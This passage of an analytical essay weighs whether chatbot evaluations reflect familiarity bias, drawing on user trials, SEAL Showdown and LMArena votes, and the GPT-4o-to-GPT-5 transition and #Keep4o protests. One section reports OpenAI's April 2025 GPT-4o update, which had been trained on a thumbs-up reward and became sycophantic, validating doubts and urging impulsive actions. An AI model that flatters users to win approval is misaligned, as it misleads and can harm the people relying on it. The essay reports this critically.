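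Five days may be too short for people to get bored. Everyone also had the same number of conversations, so there were no newcomers to compare them with on the fifth day. The rise could reflect mere exposure, or people may have learned what to ask.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a similar rise over 14 days with PAIR, a chatbot for emotional support. The average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. People's messages became 4.3% shorter each day, and were about 44% shorter by the last day, but people used PAIR about as often as before. They probably needed fewer words because they knew how PAIR would respond, so the drop in message length could be mistaken for a loss of interest if viewed alone. The falling times in *Connect With Me* may have had the same cause.

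Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied people who already had an AI companion. Once a week for four weeks, 110 of them talked to a generic chatbot, and about three quarters stayed to the end. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but their perceptions of the two began to converge from the third week. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. People may carry expectations from one chatbot to the next, and may need several conversations with a new chatbot before its unfamiliarity stops affecting how they judge it. However, the researchers did not assign the companions, so people who generally see chatbots as friendly could have seen both that way. The study measured perceptions, such as whether the chatbot seemed able to think and plan, but not which of the two people preferred.

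### Decline within one dialogue

If people tire of a model's style quickly, they might like its answers less even within one long conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) tracked opinions over a 23-turn negotiation exercise. At each turn, participants saw one reply written by a person and one by a small version of Llama 3, in random order, and chose the one that fitted better. They rated all the replies afterwards. The researchers gave each of the 38 participants only about half of the turns to avoid tiring them.

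On a 5-point scale of overall quality, ratings of the model's replies fell by 0.029 points a turn relative to the human-written ones, or about 0.6 points over the whole dialogue. But the pairwise choices had no statistically significant trend. In 20 of the 23 turns, most participants preferred the human-written reply, but the share preferring the model's reply varied widely, from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19.

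Preferences may still have changed. Lu and colleagues round the estimated slope for the model's share to −0.01 a turn, which corresponds to a drop of between 11 and 33 percentage points over the dialogue. With so few participants and such uneven turns, even a drop that large could be due to chance.

A clear decline would not have been evidence of boredom either. Lu and colleagues think ratings fell because the model wrote worse replies as the conversation grew longer. The two explanations are hard to separate when everyone reads the turns in the same order. It would help to show the late replies, with a summary for context, to people who had not read the earlier ones. If they also rated those replies poorly, the cause would be the quality of the writing.

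### Adding a choice to a long trial

None of these trials exposed people to one style for weeks and then had them compare it with another. Before their main trial, Kirk and colleagues tested their chatbot on 297 people, who in one task talked to four versions at once and ranked them by preference. If participants in the month-long trial had done the same task on the last day, their rankings would have shown whether a month with a warm chatbot changes which version people choose or only how they use the rating scale.

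*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a measure that could also end such a trial. After a conversation, participants chose whether to have a future conversation with the same chatbot or a different one, knowing that the choice would be carried out for a random 1% of them. This gave them more reason to answer carefully than a purely hypothetical question would. But switching meant getting both a different model and different instructions, so the choice was not purely about style.

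Work tasks are a larger gap in the evidence. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula may hardly notice whether a chatbot is warm, or may find the warmth annoying from the first day. The policy debates in the trial by Kirk and colleagues come closest to impersonal use. Their analysis allowed trends to differ by style and by topic, but not by the combination of the two, so it does not show whether warmth lost its appeal as quickly in policy debates as in conversations about personal problems.

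A final vote would need a manageable sample. Under the invented spread of ratings above, newcomers would choose the warm chatbot over the cold one 65% of the time, and people who had used it for a month would choose it 61% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 2,300 votes from each group. Each of the five versions in the trial had about 400 users, so six votes per person would nearly be enough. Some extra votes would be needed because one person's votes tend to resemble each other.

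## Choices between a model in use and a replacement

Outside trials, people often compare a chatbot they have used for weeks with another one, because companies keep replacing models already in use. But these people usually chose their chatbot themselves, so they may prefer it for the reasons they chose it rather than because they are used to it.

### The incumbent model against a hidden opponent

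Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking built from comparisons made during ordinary conversations. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, gives its contributors free access to a chat application where they can switch between models from several companies at any time. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which they can refuse before seeing any answers. If they accept, the model they have been using (the incumbent) and an opponent both answer the next message. They choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad" without knowing which model wrote which. The application then reveals the models' names and suggests switching to the winner.

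Users may recognize the model in use even when the names are hidden, because they have just been reading its earlier answers. Its usual speed is another clue, since both new answers appear on screen as the models write them.

The rating model includes a term for being the incumbent. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out the style terms, it amounts to

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + a + κc)

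where c is 1 if A is the incumbent and −1 if B is, κ is the incumbent's average advantage, and a is a constant that can absorb a preference for one side. A κ of 0.1 would be worth about 17 Elo points to the incumbent. A negative κ would mean that people tend to favour the opponent.

The value of κ isn't in the report, its appendix, Scale AI's follow-up post from November 2025 (*SEAL Showdown*), or the ranking's current online description (Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology*).

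Even a large positive κ would not establish familiarity bias, because users may already have chosen the model that suits them. Suppose two models are equally popular overall, but half of users prefer X's answers 60% of the time and the other half prefer Y's 60% of the time. If everyone uses the model that suits them, the incumbent wins 60% of comparisons, a lead of about 70 Elo points, even if exposure has no effect. The suggestion to switch to the winner would strengthen this sorting. Tastes seem to differ between groups of users. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that adding users' professions to Showdown's rating model made it fit the votes significantly better, even after they controlled for topic. Refusals could lower κ if people mostly accept a comparison when the incumbent has just disappointed them.

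Scale AI could learn more by showing only a random half of voters the suggestion to switch. Those voters would probably use the winner more than the others would. If they also favoured it more in later blind comparisons with the same opponent, the extra use would be the likely reason.

Length had a strong effect on Showdown's votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If neither side of the screen has an advantage, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer's lead equals about 177 Elo points. Only 120 points separated the first and last of the 13 models in the September 2025 ranking. Two thousand tokens is an extreme difference, but the effect of a replacement's longer answers could still easily outweigh a modest preference for the model in use.

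The November post examined whether comparing models in the middle of a conversation had hurt GPT-5's reasoning version, which ranked nineteenth at its default setting while a version of GPT-5 made for chat tied for first. Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts to test the reasoning version against 12 other models. It lost most of its decisive votes against 11 of them and won about a third overall. (The post gives a total of 846 comparisons, but the counts for each opponent add up to 918.) Interrupting conversations therefore can't be the main reason for the low rank. The test does not measure the incumbent's advantage, because the prompts and raters changed along with the setting.

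### Later votes in the same conversation

Arena voters do not choose between a model in use and its replacement, but when they continue a conversation after voting, two new models take over from the winning answer. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. In the data LMArena analysed in July 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation, and one conversation had 118 votes.

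Counting votes from later rounds lowered the scores of the Gemini models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B. It raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and barely changed ChatGPT-4o's results. Both models in a later round are new to the conversation, so a general penalty for newcomers can't explain these differences.

The Gemini models declined less after a winning Gemini answer. This could be because voters became familiar with Gemini's answers within minutes, or because a Gemini model continues a conversation more smoothly from a Gemini answer. The second explanation is plausible because a language model bases each word on the whole conversation so far. If another model wrote part of it, a Gemini model may copy a layout it handles badly or build on an assumption it would not have made. Voters would then be right to reject its answer, because it would be worse.

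Rounds that follow a tie could help separate these explanations. Suppose a voter has just read a Gemini answer on the left and a Claude answer on the right, and the site then draws a Gemini model. The voter has read the same two answers whichever side the new model appears on, but the model continues from a Gemini answer only if it is on the left. If Gemini models won equally often on both sides, continuing from a Gemini answer would not explain their advantage. If they won more often on the left, context would be the more likely cause, although voters might also want each side to stay consistent. Researchers could test this with LMArena's public dataset of 140,000 conversations, which records the order of votes and the full text.

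### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outside arenas, most people meet a new model when a product they already use changes. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT but kept its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, the company ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response.

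OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was too eager to please, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's posts contain no evidence of a novelty effect, in which users would have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it within days. They don't give the length of the A/B test, the number of users or any results over time. The people who liked the new version in the test may have gone on liking it while others objected. OpenAI was also worried that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, behaviour that some users may have welcomed. The case is good evidence that short-term approval can favour a worse model,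 but it gives much less reason to think that the approval would have faded.

OpenAI kept the model's name and did not announce the update in advance, so the first reactions are unlikely to be due to excitement about a launch or loyalty to an older model's name.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 changed the name, the style and the available choices at once. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI removed it. Its replacement was a router that chose either a fast model or a slower reasoning model to answer each message, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

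Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

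GPT-4o's return was temporary. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that the users who wanted GPT-4o back had needed time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said that newer models had more personality and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

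The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty could choose it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the choice. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o, so people who valued GPT-4o's warmth had less reason to keep selecting it.

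A decline in resistance is also consistent with a primacy effect, since users may have learned to work with the new models. But OpenAI was changing those models in response to the complaints, so the usage figures cannot show how much of the decline came from users learning and how much from the models improving.

Users' habits may also influence GPT-5's router. OpenAI's system card lists "when users switch models" and preference rates among the signals used to train the router. If people switch away from a model because it feels unfamiliar, the router could learn to use that model less, even for questions that it answers better.

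### What the protesters wrote

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described an attachment to it as a companion. These figures include the 6% that described both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

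Users seem to have resented losing the choice of model in itself. Lai found that 52% of posts calling the change "forced" or something similar used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so the 52% figure is rough. Psychological reactance, the urge to resist a restriction on one's freedom, could make people demand GPT-4o back even if they liked its answers no better than GPT-5's.

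Wu's much larger collection contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classified the posts. It identified 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each of these could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuing relationship | 36.7% |
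| Interaction style and response quality | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

The second category combines style with quality, which a test for familiarity bias needs to separate. A post praising GPT-4o's natural tone could come from someone who was used to that tone or from someone who would have liked it on first reading.

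Both samples are also heavily self-selected, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, at about ten posts per account. The percentages describe the campaign's arguments and don't measure how common those views were among ChatGPT's users.

Complaints about performance appeared alongside the grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English posts from just after the switch, treats them as a separate category. One person it quotes found GPT-5 better than the previous version on some tasks but behind competitors on others.

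### Comparing the two models without their names

If GPT-5 wrote worse answers, people should also have preferred GPT-4o when they didn't know which model was which. An anonymous X user tested this with a website that showed visitors pairs of answers from GPT-4o and the non-reasoning version of GPT-5, and told them at the end which model they had chosen more often. VentureBeat reported that the results people posted were split, with at most a slight majority for either model. These people had chosen to take the test and to post their results. The article's figure of 213,000 is a count of views, not participants.

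Showdown offers indirect evidence from a larger group. In September 2025, the chat version of GPT-5 ranked first, 44 points above GPT-4.1, the model that Showdown's users talked to most. With a gap of that size, GPT-5 would be expected to win about 56% of votes between the two. GPT-4o was not ranked, but the result makes it unlikely that people in general found GPT-5's chat version unpleasant to read.

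However, ChatGPT's router sometimes gave users a reasoning model instead of the chat version. GPT-5's reasoning version did badly in Showdown even when voters didn't know its name, so some people who complained about GPT-5 may have been reacting to answers that many others would also have disliked.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotional conversations, ran each five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge on their own assessment platform score all 2,100 answers out of 10.

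| Quality scored | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. That conclusion is too strong. They instructed every model to "be warm", which may have removed the difference that people noticed in ChatGPT. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the main GPT-5 model, and the median scores of 9 left little room to detect an improvement. An AI judge may give the same score to two answers that feel quite different to a person who has talked to one of the models every day.

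A better test would use human raters whose past use of the models is known. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had evaluators talk to GPT-4o and GPT-5 at the same time as Model A and Model B, with the labels randomised for each conversation. The evaluators rated 13 aspects of each model's personality and gave an overall preference on a 7-point scale. The same procedure could test for familiarity by comparing evaluators who had used GPT-4o for a year with others who had hardly used it. If only the experienced group preferred GPT-4o, a general loss of quality could not be the reason, although that group might have started using GPT-4o because they already liked its style.

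### Measuring the effect of a name

A name can influence a vote even when the answers stay the same. In the Russian experiment, people shifted towards human-written answers once they knew which ones came from AI. To test for this effect with two chatbots, researchers could show everyone the same pair of answers, with the correct names for half the participants and swapped names for the other half.

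Suppose GPT-4o's answer wins 62% of votes under its own name and 45% when the label says GPT-5. On the Bradley–Terry scale these shares are 0.49 and −0.20. If the writing and the name add up on that scale, then

effect of the writing = (0.49 + (−0.20)) / 2 ≈ 0.14, or 25 Elo points

effect of the name = (0.49 − (−0.20)) / 2 ≈ 0.35, or 60 Elo points

In this invented case, most of GPT-4o's lead would come from its name. The researchers could check this with a third group that saw no names, where GPT-4o's answer should win about 54% of that group's votes. The effect of the name would still include both reputation and loyalty, so the researchers would need to compare former GPT-4o users with other people to separate the two.

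OpenAI may have data that approximate a swap of one model for another. When its system moved a sensitive conversation to another model, some users presumably believed they were still reading GPT-4o, particularly before the company publicly confirmed the practice on 27 September 2025. Their ratings of those answers would show how they judged a different model under the old name. Because emotional conversations differ from ordinary ones, the comparison would have to be between conversations that barely triggered the switch and those that came close but did not.

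### Explaining resistance to a new model

Familiarity, attachment, disrupted work habits and a drop in quality could each make people want an old model back, but these explanations predict different results in blind comparisons and over time.

| Explanation | Blind votes by the old model's users | After months with the new model | People new to both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | Favour the old model | Preference shrinks | Don't favour the old model |
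| Attachment | Roughly even, unless users recognise their model | Loss may still hurt | Don't favour the old model |
| Disrupted work habits | Favour the old model on prompts written for it | Preference shrinks as users adapt | Don't favour the old model |
| Lost quality | Favour the old model | Preference lasts | Favour the old model |

Attachment has the most direct evidence, since it was the most common reason in Wu's data and twice as common as dependence in Lai's. But attachment doesn't necessarily affect votes. In the month-long trial of warm chatbots, people became more attached to the chatbots while finding them less engaging, so someone can grieve for a model even if they no longer prefer its answers.

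Work habits probably explain less of the protest, but perhaps more of the inconvenience that users didn't complain about. A person who has spent months refining prompts for GPT-4o may get worse results from GPT-5 with the same prompts. Blind votes on those prompts would favour GPT-4o, but votes on new ones might not. As with a familiar layout, GPT-4o's advantage would be real for that person but irrelevant to a public ranking.

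Any loss of quality is hard to judge because OpenAI changed some of the disputed behaviour on purpose. Wu notes that OpenAI presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement over GPT-4o. A user who relied on the old model for comfort could accurately notice the same change and consider it a loss. The blind results are evidence against a large decline in ordinary single answers, but they don't cover long personal conversations, where many of the complaints arose.

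Familiarity with GPT-4o's style has the least direct support as an explanation, because none of these studies measured how much each person had used the model. OpenAI could compare reactions to the retirements of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about seven months after the original GPT-5 appeared, so nobody had used it for nearly as long as GPT-4o's most loyal users had used GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's warmth could also explain a difference between the two groups of users. It would be more informative to check within each group whether people who had used the model for more months were more likely to rate its replacement poorly at first, and whether their ratings then recovered.
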